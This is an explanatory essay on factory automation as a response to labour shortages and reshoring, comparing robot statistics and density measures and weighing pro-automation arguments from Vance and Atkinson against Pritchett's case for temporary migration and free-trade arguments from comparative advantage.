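# Automation as an answer to labour shortages and reshoring in manufacturing

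## Labour shortages, reshoring and factory automation: the terms and the present state

Factory automation means having machines do tasks that workers did before. In rich countries with ageing populations, it has become a common answer to two problems. Manufacturers say they cannot fill jobs on the factory floor, and governments want more of the goods their countries buy to be made domestically, which would create more of these jobs to fill.

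Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid-robot maker Agility, argues that the people who do repetitive manual work are nearing retirement, that younger workers do not seek those jobs, and that US policy is adding to the number of jobs. Her argument appears in *Robots Fill the Labour Shortage at American Companies* (Davies, 2026), a *Financial Times* article that the newspaper *Al Bayan* ran in Arabic. Johnson has a commercial interest in this argument because her company sells robots. Her description also fits two different situations, and the right remedy depends on which one a manufacturer is in.

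### Scarce labour and expensive labour

A labour shortage exists when employers want to hire more workers at the going wage than are willing to take the jobs. Labour can also be available but expensive, so that at the wage needed to attract workers, the product costs more than customers will pay or more than a foreign competitor charges.

Suppose a plant wants 100 assemblers but can hire only 80 at $22 an hour, leaving it 20 short. Raising the wage to $27 might bring in all 100, but the plant would then have to find out whether it could still sell at a profit. It would probably have to pay its existing staff the new rate as well, so its wage bill would rise from $1,760 an hour (80 × $22) to $2,700 (100 × $27). The 20 new workers would therefore cost an extra $940 an hour, or $47 each, though each would earn only $27. An employer might well leave the posts empty at that price and continue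 to report that it cannot find people. A vacancy count would include the 20 empty posts without showing how much it would cost to fill them.

The distinction between a labour shortage and expensive labour matters when judging robots because it affects whether they displace anyone. A machine that does a job nobody will take at the wage offered adds output without putting anyone out of work. If labour is merely expensive, the same machine may take work that someone is doing now, or would do for better pay. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's world body, also distinguishes the two in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the September 2026 summary of its yearly World Robotics report, where it expects new factories in "high-wage economies and countries facing labor shortages" to raise demand for automation.

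### Bringing back output and bringing back jobs

Offshoring is moving production, or the purchase of inputs, to another country. Reshoring is bringing production back from abroad, or choosing a domestic site for production that would otherwise have gone abroad. Successive US administrations have tried to encourage reshoring with tax breaks and tariffs.

Reshoring can bring back a factory's output without bringing back all its jobs. A plant's workforce equals its output divided by its output per worker. If a foreign factory makes a million units a year with 500 people, each accounts for 2,000 units. A domestic replacement with enough machinery to make 10,000 units per person needs 100 people for the same output, a fifth of the original workforce. Their jobs may also involve more maintenance and programming and less assembly.

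Davies gives the example of M3 Aerospace, a Texas supplier to the aviation and defence industries with 11 employees and one operator for each machine. Its chief executive thinks robots could let one operator look after five machines. The firm would then expect to grow faster with fewer people than it would otherwise need, which would help domestic output but do little for factory employment.

Rising robot purchases do not show that production is returning. US manufacturing employment has stayed almost flat, and spending on factory construction has fallen since 2025. Davies reports that most manufacturers are trying to get more out of their existing plants, partly through automation.

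### What a firm or a country can do

There are six broad responses to a lack of factory workers. Firms and governments usually mix them.

- Pay more, or offer better hours and conditions. This can draw in people who are not working, but much of the time it draws them from other employers. In a country whose workforce is shrinking, one factory's recruit may be another's vacancy.
- Train people. Training helps when applicants exist but lack the skill. It takes time, and a firm that pays for it may lose the trained worker to a competitor.
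- Admit workers from abroad. Employers can recruit them, but the government decides how many may come, for how long, and whether they may change jobs.
- Buy the goods or components from abroad. Foreign workers then do the work where they already live. The country gets the product and gives up making it, so this response runs directly against reshoring.
- Automate. This needs capital and a task that a machine can do. It also needs technicians, and a recent US index of labour shortages cited by Davies puts the people who install and maintain automated systems among the scarcest skilled workers of all.
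- Produce less. A plant can turn down orders or drop a shift. It is what happens when the other five fail, though an ageing country with fewer consumers may also choose it for some goods.

### Robots, fixed machines and software

The IFR's statistics largely follow an international standard, ISO 8373. According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the standard defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes". The manipulator is a chain of jointed or sliding segments, usually an arm, and an axis is one direction in which it can turn or slide. "Reprogrammable" means that new instructions can change its motions without any physical alteration. "Multipurpose" means that it can be physically altered to do a different kind of job, so an arm that welds car doors could be given a new gripper and used to stack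 boxes.

Fixed machines such as bottling lines and stamping presses each do only one job. They replaced a great deal of human labour long before robots did, and at high volumes they are often faster than robots. The IFR leaves most of this equipment out of its robot count, including the machines that place components on circuit boards, and the omission is large. The Japan Robot Association's *Quarterly Statistics, July–September 2026* shows that its members exported 5,066 machines for mounting electronic components, worth ¥103.3 billion, and 7,499 welding robots, worth ¥18.8 billion, in that quarter. A country can therefore automate heavily, especially in electronics, without much of it appearing in the robot figures.

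A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a lighter industrial robot designed to work near people without a safety cage. The trade publication The Robot Report describes cobots as force- and power-limited systems, which means the arm's strength is limited to make contact with a person less dangerous. According to Robotics 24/7's *A3: Robot orders grow 6.6% in 2025*, North American companies ordered 7,212 cobots in 2025 for $241 million. Cobots made up 19.6% of all robots ordered and 10.7% of the total order value. Their average price was about $33,000, roughly half that of other robots.

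Humanoid robots have a roughly human form. They are attractive because they might fit into factories without a rebuilt production line, since the aisles, steps, tools and workbenches are already sized for people. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes companies as moving beyond prototypes. It also says that humanoids must match ordinary automation on cycle time (how long each repetition of a task takes), energy use and maintenance cost to compete with it, and that they need human-level dexterity to fill gaps in the workforce.

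AI software for inspection or scheduling does no physical work. After a camera system spots a cracked casting, a person or robot arm still has to take it off the line. Someone also has to load the machines that a scheduling program assigns to each order. Such software can save inspectors and planners time without easing the shortage of assemblers, and robot statistics do not include it. The distinction between AI software and robots is less clear when similar software controls a robot arm, because ISO 8373 includes perception and planning algorithms in robot technology.

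A systems integrator is a firm that designs, installs and programs a robot for a particular factory task, along with the conveyors, sensors and other equipment around it. Simple jobs may not need an integrator. Müller says the supply of integrators is quite often the bottleneck for smaller manufacturers without engineers of their own. Müller also notes that the share of companies using any robots at all is still rather small.

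### How many robots, and where

About 5 million industrial robots were working in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed 603,000 new robots that year, 11% more than in 2024, according to IFR data reported in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026). China installed 59% of them. The United States overtook Japan as the second-largest market, and installations in the European Union fell by 11%. The table combines the 2025 installations from World Robotics 2026 with the latest density figures, for 2024, from the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

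| Country | Robots installed, 2025 | Change on 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% | 62 |

Japan, South Korea and Germany have old or fast-ageing populations, and all three installed fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024. One year's purchases depend heavily on what a few big industries are building, so the drop is weak evidence on whether ageing leads to automation, though it does show that robot installations don't always rise as a population ages.

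The installation figures come from nearly all the world's robot suppliers and are fairly reliable. The estimated stock of 5 million robots is less so. The IFR adds up installations over the past 12 years, assuming that every robot leaves service after exactly 12 years, except in Japan, where the robot association reports its own figure. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be more accurate, while Müller notes that some of the cheap models now on sale may last less than five. Longer service lives would make the estimate too low and shorter ones would make it too high, and nobody knows how far these errors offset each other.

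The IFR forecasts 655,000 robot installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its last forecast for 2025, 575,000, was too low, although the IFR might be expected to be optimistic because it represents more than 3,000 organisations, including robot makers.

Orders give a more recent picture, though a robot can spend months in transit or at an integrator's workshop before it is installed. North American companies ordered 10,989 robots in the third quarter of 2026, 24.8% more than a year before, according to figures from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the region's trade body, cited in *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly* (O’Shei, 2026). Carmakers' orders rose by only 7.5%, while those of car-parts suppliers rose by 90.4% and those of semiconductor and electronics firms by 97.6%. Cobots made up nearly 17% of the total.

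A single quarter's figures can overstate growth. The trade site I-Connect007 reported that robot orders grew by just 2.0% in the first half of 2026, to 17,995, and that carmakers' orders fell by a quarter. Orders for the first nine months came to about 29,000 robots, roughly a tenth more than in the same months of 2025. Most robots in the United States are imported, and in October 2026 the White House postponed extra duties on them.

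### Robot density and its traps

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees, a measure that makes large and small countries comparable. South Korea leads the 2024 ranking with 1,220, followed by Singapore (818), Germany (449), Japan (446), Sweden (377), Denmark (329), Slovenia (315), the United States (307), Taiwan (302) and Switzerland (294). The world average is 132.

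A country's score in the ranking depends on what it makes, because a few industries buy most of the robots. The ranking therefore doesn't directly measure how modern each country's factories are, although people often read it that way. Electronics and car making each took a little under a quarter of the world's new robots in 2024. In the United States, the car industry took 13,500 of about 38,000 new robots in 2025, according to preliminary IFR figures, while food, metals and machinery, and electronics took about 3,000 each. If car plants in two countries have 1,500 robots per 10,000 workers and all other plants have 150, a country where cars employ 5% of factory workers has a density of about 218, and one where they employ 15% has a density of about 353, even though equivalent plants in the two countries are equally automated.

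Robot density also rises when employment falls. The United States had 393,700 factory robots in 2024 (IFR, 2025), and its density of 307 implies about 12.8 million manufacturing employees. If a recession eliminated a tenth of those jobs and firms bought no robots, density would rise to 341 and the country would move from eighth place to sixth.

Robot density depends heavily on the employment figure used, as in China's case. For 2023 the IFR ranked China third in the world with 470 robots per 10,000 employees, ahead of Germany and Japan, according to Robotics 24/7's *Global robot density hits 162 units, up 118% since 2016*. For 2024 it ranks 22nd, with 166. Its density fell because the IFR switched to updated labour data from China's statistics bureau, even though the number of robots in Chinese factories passed 2 million that year. The old density implied a manufacturing workforce of between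 32 and 43 million, and the new one implies about 122 million. The same change helped lower the published world average for 2024 from 177 to 132.

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States in 2025, but on the new workforce figure this was only about 29 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with about 30 in the United States and 36 in Japan. On the old figure, China's rate would have been around three times the American one.

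## The case for automating factories at home

Politicians who want less immigration, researchers who worry about Chinese competition and companies that sell machines all argue for more automation in domestic factories. Most of them accept some version of four premises:

1. A country needs to make many of its own goods, because its security and its ability to invent new products depend on it.
2. In a rich country, factory labour is too scarce or too expensive for domestic plants to compete with foreign ones on wages.
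3. Cheap labour weakens firms' incentive to innovate, whether they find it abroad or hire it at home through immigration.
4. Machines raise output per worker, and this allows firms to pay higher wages.

Supporters of automating factories at home argue that a rich country should put more machines in its factories instead of looking for cheaper workers. How much to pay for security is a political judgement, but the rest of their argument is mostly factual claims that evidence could refute.

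### Why make things at home

US Vice President JD Vance argued all four points to technology founders in March 2025, in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025). He said political leaders had been wrong to expect rich countries to keep designing products while poorer countries made them. Designers and manufacturers share know-how and sometimes employees, so the places that make things get good at designing them too.

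Vance's example on security was shipbuilding. During the Second World War, American shipyards built three Liberty cargo ships every two days. They now build about five commercial ships a year, 0.1% of the world's total, while China builds more than all other countries combined. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a similar point about semiconductors, batteries and aerospace in *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, and complains that the United States has no national robotics strategy.

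The claim about design would be wrong if countries that moved their factories abroad went on inventing as much as similar countries that kept theirs. The claim about security would be weaker if allies or stockpiles could reliably supply the same goods in a war.

Automated factories also create a new dependence on foreign suppliers, because no major US firm mass-produces industrial robots. The United States imported $707 million of them in 2024, according to *A Time to Act* (2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. For now, the suppliers are mostly allies. Nearly two-thirds of these imports came from Japan, Germany and South Korea, and only 4% came from China.

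### High wages and too few robots

Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder and a co-author of that report, starts from labour costs. A machine's payback period, the time it takes to save what it cost to buy and install, is shorter where wages are higher. A robot that costs $100,000 and saves 2,000 hours of work a year pays for itself in two years where labour costs $25 an hour and in ten where labour costs $5, ignoring upkeep. High-wage countries should therefore have the most robots.

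ITIF compared each country's robot density in 2022 with the density its manufacturing wages would predict. The United States had 70% of its predicted density and ranked 13th. South Korea had 8.5 times its predicted density and China 12.5 times. The Chinese figure relies on an outdated estimate of the country's manufacturing workforce. Using the newer estimate would lower it to about four times, if nothing else in the calculation changed, and China would still be far ahead of the United States.

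Atkinson blames investors for much of the American shortfall. In ITIF's *I Haven’t Worked in Industry, But I’m Right About America’s Robot Problem* (2025), he argues that Wall Street judges companies by their return on net assets, which discourages them from buying equipment. A firm that earns $10 million on $50 million of assets has a return of 20%. If it spends $10 million on robots that add $1 million a year to its profit, its profit rises but its return falls to about 18%. Atkinson also notes that Congress abolished a tax credit for new machinery in 1986, while Chinese officials subsidise robots and press firms to install them.

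Only 8.3% of US manufacturers used robots in a 2023 survey by the National Science Foundation. Another 14% thought robots were relevant to their business but did not use them, 21% did not know whether they were relevant, and 55% said the technology did not apply to them. Atkinson finds it shockingly high that 76% either do not want robots or do not know whether they are relevant, and suspects that managers are behind the times. Some of those managers may be right, though, because a small workshop that makes a different part every day has little repetitive work for a robot to do.

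Atkinson argues for public money on the grounds that a firm captures only about half of the total benefit from its new equipment, with the rest going to others. Firms will therefore buy less equipment than would be best for the country. In July 2026 ITIF called for a 25% tax credit for firms that adopt technology to raise productivity.

Davies reports that Atkinson told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that the United States must double or triple its robotic automation within five to eight years or lose much of its remaining manufacturing to China. Atkinson said the country was nowhere near doing so. If he means the number of robots in use, which was 393,700 in 2024, doubling it in eight years would require about 49,000 extra robots a year, and tripling it in five years would require about 157,000. These figures exclude replacements for worn-out robots. The country installed only about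 38,500 robots in 2025, including replacements.

Atkinson also thinks it matters where firms install robots. China is fitting new factories with the latest equipment from the start, while American firms are mostly adding machines to old plants, which is harder. He fears that at this rate the United States might take 25 or 30 years to build everything it needs. Without more investment in machines, he thinks only tariffs or similar barriers, or a much weaker dollar, could stop American manufacturing from shrinking further.

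The premise about labour costs would be wrong if factories could fill their vacancies by raising pay and still sell at a profit. A calculation in Bank of America Institute's *Manufacturing* (2025) suggests that some could. Wages are 18.4% of revenue, so a price rise of about 3.7% would cover a 20% pay rise. But a firm that raised its prices might lose customers who can easily switch to imports.

Automation might also save too little to offset the higher cost of manufacturing in the US. Harry Moser runs the Reshoring Initiative, a group that promotes domestic production. In *The National Question Should Not Be Whether To Reshore, But Rather How!* (2026), published by AMT, a trade association for makers of manufacturing machinery, he says that US manufacturing costs are 50% higher than China's and 10 to 20% higher than those of most other developed countries. He presents automation as a way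 to narrow both gaps.

Suppose a product costs $100 to make in China and $150 in the United States. If wages are 18.4% of the American cost, or about $28, a plant with no workers would still have costs of about $122 before paying for its machines. To match China, automation would also have to cut other costs, for instance by reducing waste or making suppliers' components cheaper. Labour savings could more plausibly close the smaller cost gap with other rich countries.

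### Cheap labour as a "crutch"

Vance called cheap labour "a crutch that inhibits innovation" and a drug to which too many American firms had become addicted. A firm that can cut its costs by moving to a low-wage country or hiring low-paid immigrants has less reason to spend money on finding a better way to make its product. Without those options, a machine or a new process becomes the obvious way to save.

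Vance mentioned the common argument that a higher minimum wage leads McDonald's to install more ordering kiosks. He declined to say whether minimum wages are wise, but said it was good for companies to innovate when they lack cheap labour. He also said productivity had stagnated in nearly every country that "imported large amounts of cheap labor", naming Canada and the United Kingdom, and called the connection "very direct". Those examples are weak evidence by themselves because many other things affect a country's productivity.

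Vance has applied the same reasoning outside factories. In remarks published by The Post Millennial, he said of farm employers who say they need workers that "my favorite solution for those problems is automation", and he ruled out an amnesty for illegal immigrants. In November 2025 he told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that illegal immigration and too little building had made housing expensive, according to PolitiFact, which found little evidence that immigrants were a primary cause. In a raw transcript in PolitiQuote's *Sean Hannity*, the two men discuss robots that could frame, roof, wire and paint a house. Such robots would let builders put up more homes without bringing in more workers.

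NumbersUSA, a group that campaigns for lower immigration, argues in *Mass Immigration Is Holding Back American Modernization* that legal visa programmes and illegal hiring keep American manufacturers and farms using outdated, low-productivity methods.

Vance's claim would be in doubt if firms that lost access to cheap workers mostly cut production or moved abroad instead of buying more machines. Economists can check this by comparing similar firms that face different supplies of labour, as Katja Mann and Dario Pozzoli do with Danish data in a study described by IZA, a labour-economics institute. The claim also covers both adopting technology and inventing it, which may not go together. A factory that buys a Japanese robot because it cannot find welders has adopted a new technology but hasn't invented anything, so scarce labour might increase robot purchases without making a country more inventive.

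### From higher output to higher pay

Vance believes that technology raises the value of labour in the long run. Suppose a worker adds $50 of value an hour, and a machine that costs $20 an hour raises this to $100. After paying for the machine, the firm has an extra $30 an hour, which it can share with the worker, keep as profit or pass on to customers through lower prices. The worker's share depends on how easily the firm could replace them and how hard other employers compete for staff.

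Vance cited the cash machine as an example. He said people in the 1970s feared it would eliminate bank tellers, but it made tellers more productive, and more people now work in customer service in finance than when it was invented. That category is much broader than bank tellers, so its growth doesn't show what happened to tellers.

Vance accepts that innovation sometimes disrupts the labour market, but he considers other threats to jobs more serious. In a post on X quoted in NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job*, he rejected the comparison between technological progress and globalisation, and he regards worries about AI as a distraction from trade and immigration. His view would be hard to defend if workers' pay generally stayed flat or fell after automation while output per worker rose. It would also be weaker if displaced workers lost more than those who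 kept their jobs gained.

### Many factory jobs or few

Supporters of automation disagree most about how many people the new factories will employ. In a television interview recorded in Grabien's *Howard Lutnick on Tariffs*, Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, predicted 5 million jobs. That would raise US manufacturing employment by nearly two-fifths. He said high-school graduates would learn to repair robots and to build air-conditioning for semiconductor factories.

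Under Lutnick's plans, starting pay would be $70,000 to $80,000 a year, according to Fortune. Axios' *Tech jobs, robots are Lutnick's vision for America's "manufacturing renaissance"* (2025) quotes him as saying that robotics at home was "cheaper than cheap labor overseas".

In April 2025 an interviewer asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the country had enough workers for a large increase in manufacturing. Bessent replied that with AI, automation and new "smart factories", "we've got all the labor force we need", according to Raw Story's *‘Remake entire US economic order’*. He expected former federal employees to fill some of the jobs.

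Lutnick's job numbers and Bessent's labour savings are compatible only if output grows enormously. If automation doubled output per worker, American factories would have to produce twice as much as they do now to keep their present workforce, and about 2.8 times as much to employ 5 million more people.

Economists at Bank of America expect reshoring to bring more output but few extra jobs. Bank of America Institute's *Battle of the titans* (2025) describes a survey that year of 56 of the bank's analysts, who together cover 1,029 companies. Of these analysts, 20% expected significant reshoring to the United States and another 40% a mild shift in some industries. Two-thirds thought that production moved to the United States would need significantly more automation than a foreign factory uses, and 54% called the lack of qualified labour a significant obstacle. The bank concluded that the new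 production lines would be mostly automated and that tariffs might help productivity more than employment.

McKenna (2025) wrote in *Bank of America says tariffs might spark a ‘reshoring’ boom* that automation might be "the key to unlocking reshoring", but the bank expected most of the production that leaves China to go to other low-cost countries. When surveyed analysts were asked where production would move if tariffs on China stayed high, only 7% of their answers named the United States, compared with 22% for Vietnam and 13% for Mexico. These expectations date from the first half of 2025, and the companies the analysts follow may have had other plans.

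The bank also reported that reshoring and foreign investment had created about 2 million US jobs in 15 years, a figure from Moser's Reshoring Initiative. The figure is based on announced jobs, which companies do not always fill. Later, in June 2026, Bessent cited roughly 90,000 new construction jobs linked to factories as evidence of a "manufacturing renaissance", according to Lichtenberg (2026), but much of that work ends when the factories open.

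Automation's supporters are also divided on immigration. In November 2025, President Donald Trump defended H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers (Rogelberg, 2025), only months after imposing steep obstacles to them. A government could without contradiction restrict low-paid immigration to encourage automation while admitting engineers to install the machines, but domestic factories would still depend partly on foreign workers.

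Vance and Atkinson want more robots for different reasons. Vance says technology should enhance the value of labour "rather than supplant" it, and that work gives people a sense of purpose money cannot replace. Atkinson accepts that robots will eliminate some jobs, expects the economy to create others, and mainly wants each worker to produce more. The NSF used to restrict one of its robotics programmes to machines that complement workers. ITIF says this slowed the development of robots that could greatly raise productivity, and it wants Congress not to fund any new NSF robotics programme that restores the restriction.

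## The case for admitting workers or importing goods instead

The world as a whole has plenty of workers, and they are scarce in rich countries largely because those countries restrict immigration. Supporters of automation mostly treat a rich country's supply of workers as fixed, or want to reduce it by admitting fewer immigrants. Some economists instead want to admit more foreign workers for a few years at a time. Free traders would rather keep buying the goods these workers make in their own countries.

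### Why Pritchett prefers people to robots

In *People Over Robots*, a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the development economist Lant Pritchett argued for admitting workers. He starts from the fact that the same person can earn much more in a rich country than in a poor one.

Pritchett (2019), in *The Future of Jobs Is Facing One, Maybe Two, of the Biggest*, gives estimates of the gap between what low-skilled workers from 40 countries earn in the United States and what they earn at home. He and two colleagues compared workers of the same age, sex, schooling and birthplace in each location. Based on wages from around 2000, adjusted for price differences, Indian workers earned $23,846 a year in the United States and at most $4,021 in India. Nigerians earned $18,689 in the United States and at most $1,186 in Nigeria. The average across all 40 countries was $10.51 an hour in the United States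 and $2.28 at home.

The estimates already allow for the fact that people who migrate may be unusually able or determined, which would exaggerate the gap. Pritchett concludes that most of the gap comes from where people work. A cleaner or labourer produces more in a country with better firms, equipment and roads.

He analyses immigration limits the way economists analyse import quotas. In 1987, US quotas kept the price of sugar at 48.1 cents a kilogram when imported sugar would have cost 18.5 cents, which had the same effect on the price as a 160% tariff. By the same calculation, the limits on low-skilled workers are equivalent to an average tariff of 361%.

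Pritchett's best-known example is the truck driver, who earns about $23 an hour in the United States and about $4 in poor countries. In an earlier version of the calculation, *Why Are Geniuses Destroying Jobs in Uganda?* (Center for Global Development, 2017), he assumed that employers might have to offer double the home wage, because few people would leave home for a small raise. That would be $8 an hour, about a third of the American rate. A self-driving system that cost $150,000 and saved 2,000 hours of driving a year would pay for itself in just over three years if a driver cost $23 an hour, but would take more than nine if a driver cost $8.

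Inventors respond to American wages. Pritchett thinks this wastes talent, because brilliant engineers, among the scarcest workers in the world, spend their time saving the labour of drivers and warehouse staff, who are among the most abundant. Economists across the political spectrum accept that inventors would work harder on clean energy if polluters paid for the damage done by carbon emissions, and he argues that an artificially high price for labour likewise draws inventors towards replacing workers. "False necessity is the mother of dumb invention", he said in a debate with the MIT economist Simon Johnson, transcribed in Brookings' *People over Robots* (2023).

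The resulting machines spread to countries where labour is cheap. Pritchett's examples include self-checkout in Kenyan supermarkets and an automated car park at an airport in Uganda, where about three-quarters of the population is under 30.

Pritchett and Vance agree that scarce labour encourages firms to invent and buy labour-saving machines, but they disagree about whether that is good. Vance wants American wages to guide inventors, while Pritchett thinks inventors should respond to the wage at which people from anywhere in the world would come and do the job.

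Pritchett's argument is in tension with his own claims that foreigners would drive trucks at existing American wages and conditions, and that decades of immigration have had roughly no effect on the average American's pay. If a firm still pays its drivers $23 an hour, a self-driving truck saves it as much as before. Admitting drivers could still weaken the incentive to automate by filling vacancies and by slowing future pay rises as the native workforce shrinks, but by much less than the gap between $23 and $8 suggests.

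Inventions prompted by a distorted wage can also be useful. Self-driving trucks might prevent accidents, and poor countries might want them once their wages have risen.

### Time-limited visas

Pritchett expects the shortage of native workers to grow. In the debate, his rough estimate was that over the period of the official US job forecasts, the economy would add about 5 million jobs that need no degree and pay less than the median, while the native-born workforce would shrink by about 3 million. In *The political acceptability of time-limited labor mobility* (2022), he calculated that rich countries would need 454 million more working-age people in 2050 than they would have without migration to keep the 2020 ratio of working-age people to the elderly. In *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces* (2026), he writes that Africa alone will have 800 million more working-age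 people by 2050.

Few voters would accept permanent immigration on that scale. In a 2018 survey quoted by Pritchett, only 10% of Germans and 24% of Americans wanted more immigrants. He accepts that many people want to protect their national identity. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Rotational Migration* (2022), he says voters forced to choose between national identity and the need for workers will choose national identity.

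He proposes deciding who may work in the country separately from who may become a citizen. He would expand permanent immigration somewhat and add a much larger system of "rotational" visas, under which people would come to do particular jobs for a limited time and then go home. He isn't proposing open borders. In an interview with Fortune, he argued that legal routes for workers would do more to secure the US border than a wall.

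Licensed firms would run much of the system. They would recruit workers honestly, match them to jobs, train them, protect them from abuse and make sure they returned home on time. Pritchett's model is the airline industry, which was small and dangerous in 1930 and became safe through decades of regulation and investment. He admits that a good industry of this kind may never develop.

Workers could gain a great deal from being admitted to rich countries. Pritchett estimates that a worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one typically gains about $15,000 a year, after adjusting for prices. In a Gallup survey from 2009–10, 1.1 billion people said they would like to work abroad temporarily. If a quarter of them did so and each gained $15,000, they would earn about $4 trillion more a year. This total assumes that wages in rich countries would not fall after hundreds of millions of people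 arrived, which nobody has tested.

Researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, are more cautious about what migration can do for ageing countries. They call immigration "half an answer", to be combined with measures such as later retirement, and note that many of the countries that now send workers are ageing quickly too.

### A second-class workforce?

Critics usually object that guest-worker schemes create a class of people who do a country's hard work without ever belonging to it. An earlier version of Pritchett's plan proposed 3 million guest workers for the United States. In 2007 *The New York Times* described it as a Saudi-style scheme for a "labor subcaste", in a passage quoted by the financial blogger Felix Salmon. Other critics objected that the plan would separate families.

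Michael Clemens, one of Pritchett's co-authors, replied that migrants understand their own interests better than outsiders do. His response, published by the Center for Global Development, mentions a Nepali family interviewed by the newspaper who did not seem to regret that their son had gone abroad to earn ten times the local wage.

A worker can be right to accept a job abroad and still be treated badly there. Someone who would lose the right to stay if they left their employer is in a weak position to complain about unpaid overtime. Pritchett warns that recruiters and employers have an incentive to collude against migrants. He wants sending countries to help set the rules, and accepts that temporary workers might have a conditional path to citizenship.

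He also points out that nobody objects when foreign students spend years in a country without a firm promise of citizenship. The comparison is weak, because a university doesn't usually control a student's income. His other precedent is the Gulf states, which had 41.8 million migrants from poor regions and only 13.1 million natives. They show that temporary migration can work on a huge scale. But the Gulf is notorious for tying workers to their employers, so the example does little to answer the objection.

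Employers might also come to depend on guest workers. *A more productive conversation about raising workers' wages*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, gives the example of a hypothetical farmer who offers $16 an hour for a day's work in a hot field and struggles to hire. The think tank asks why economists and politicians take such complaints seriously. The US programme for temporary farm workers grew from fewer than 50,000 people in 2005 to more than 250,000 in 2021. Access to these workers gives farmers less reason to raise pay or change how they work.

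Pritchett replies that removing migrant workers doesn't necessarily help local ones. He cites research by Clemens and others on the end of a seasonal farm-worker programme in the 1960s. Farmers then bought machines or changed crops, and American farmworkers gained nothing. He also thinks there are too few native workers to fill the jobs at any wage, and that most young people don't want such work.

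If Pritchett is right, a country that admits many more temporary workers will produce more without making its own workers poorer. Vance would expect the country's productivity to stagnate. Both would expect its firms to buy fewer labour-saving machines, so evidence that immigration slows robot purchases can't show which of them is right.

### Comparative advantage

Pritchett's examples are mostly jobs that must be done locally, such as driving, cleaning hotel rooms and caring for the elderly. Most manufactured goods can instead be made abroad and imported. US visas for temporary, lower-paid work also mainly cover seasonal or short-term jobs, so a plant that needs assemblers all year would usually find it easier to import goods than to bring in guest workers.

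Importing a good is a way of using foreign labour. It can pay even when the importing country could make the good in less time, a principle called comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose a rich country and a poor country both make pumps and shirts:

| | Hours to make one pump | Hours to make one crate of shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 10 | 20 |
| Poor country | 100 | 40 |

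The rich country makes both shirts and pumps faster than the poor country does. But its workers take 20 hours to make a crate of shirts, and they could have made two pumps in that time. The poor country gives up only 0.4 of a pump for each crate, so shirts are cheaper there relative to pumps.

If the two countries trade one pump for one crate of shirts, the rich country spends 10 hours making a pump and gets shirts that would have taken it 20 hours to make. The poor country spends 40 hours making the shirts and gets a pump that would have taken it 100. The rich country has in effect used 40 hours of foreign labour without admitting any workers.

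Suppose the rich country now makes 1,000 crates of shirts at home instead of importing them, which takes 20,000 hours of labour. The workers who made the 1,000 pumps it used to export can supply 10,000 of those hours. If the other 10,000 also come from pump-making, the country has the same number of shirts but 1,000 fewer pumps for its own use. Its real income, meaning what its people can buy, has fallen. A labour shortage makes this worse because the country has no idle workers to put in the new shirt factories.

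### What robots change

Robots could reverse this result, but only if they cut the labour needed to make a crate of shirts at home to less than 10 hours, including the labour needed to build and maintain the robots. At an exchange rate of one for one, the rich country can import a crate by exporting pumps that take 10 hours to make. If robots cut the total for a crate made at home from 20 hours to 12, shirt factories become far more productive, but importing still takes less labour.

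If robots halve the time needed to make both products, making a pump and exchanging it for a crate still takes less time than making the crate at home, 5 hours instead of 10. Automation therefore favours reshoring an industry when it saves more there than in the country's export industries, or when foreign factories can't adopt the same machines. China installs more robots than any other country, so American factories can't assume that their foreign competitors will lack them.

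Free traders predict that tariffs or subsidies for domestic factories will usually lower real income, even if the factories are highly automated, because the protected plants draw workers, engineers and money away from industries that would have used them better. Supporters of automated reshoring expect higher productivity in the new plants to outweigh that loss.

Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against broad support for domestic manufacturing in *Manufactured Crisis* (2021). He thought American industry was healthier than talk of its decline suggested, and that protection had often raised costs without reviving the industries it sheltered. The economist Adam Posen, in *The Price of Nostalgia* (2021), argued that retreating from trade had failed American workers. He noted that since 2000 only one new US trade agreement, with South Korea, had required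 the US to open its market to any measurable degree. But that count leaves out China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which came before a surge in Chinese imports.

The simple example also assumes that each country's skills are fixed, but Vance argues that know-how changes with practice. If shirt-makers in the rich country started at 20 hours a crate and learned to do it in 8, a few years of losses might be worth bearing. Free traders reply that a firm expecting to improve that much could borrow to cover its early losses. The case for public support is stronger when other firms would learn from that firm for free, as Atkinson believes they often do.

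### How far free traders accept the security argument

Cheap imports are of little use if a hostile government can cut them off. Free traders have long accepted some version of this point. Adam Smith ranked defence above wealth in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), and so supported laws that favoured British shipping.

Modern free traders mostly want to keep the exception narrow. They would ask whether a good is essential in a crisis, whether its supply depends on a potential enemy, and whether stockpiles or purchases from allies would cost less than a new domestic industry. Some weapons components would pass this test, but shirts would not.

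They also point out that domestic supply can fail. In 2022 the closure of a single factory in Michigan contributed to a severe shortage of baby formula in the United States, where tariffs and regulations had kept out most foreign brands. More suppliers in more countries would have helped.

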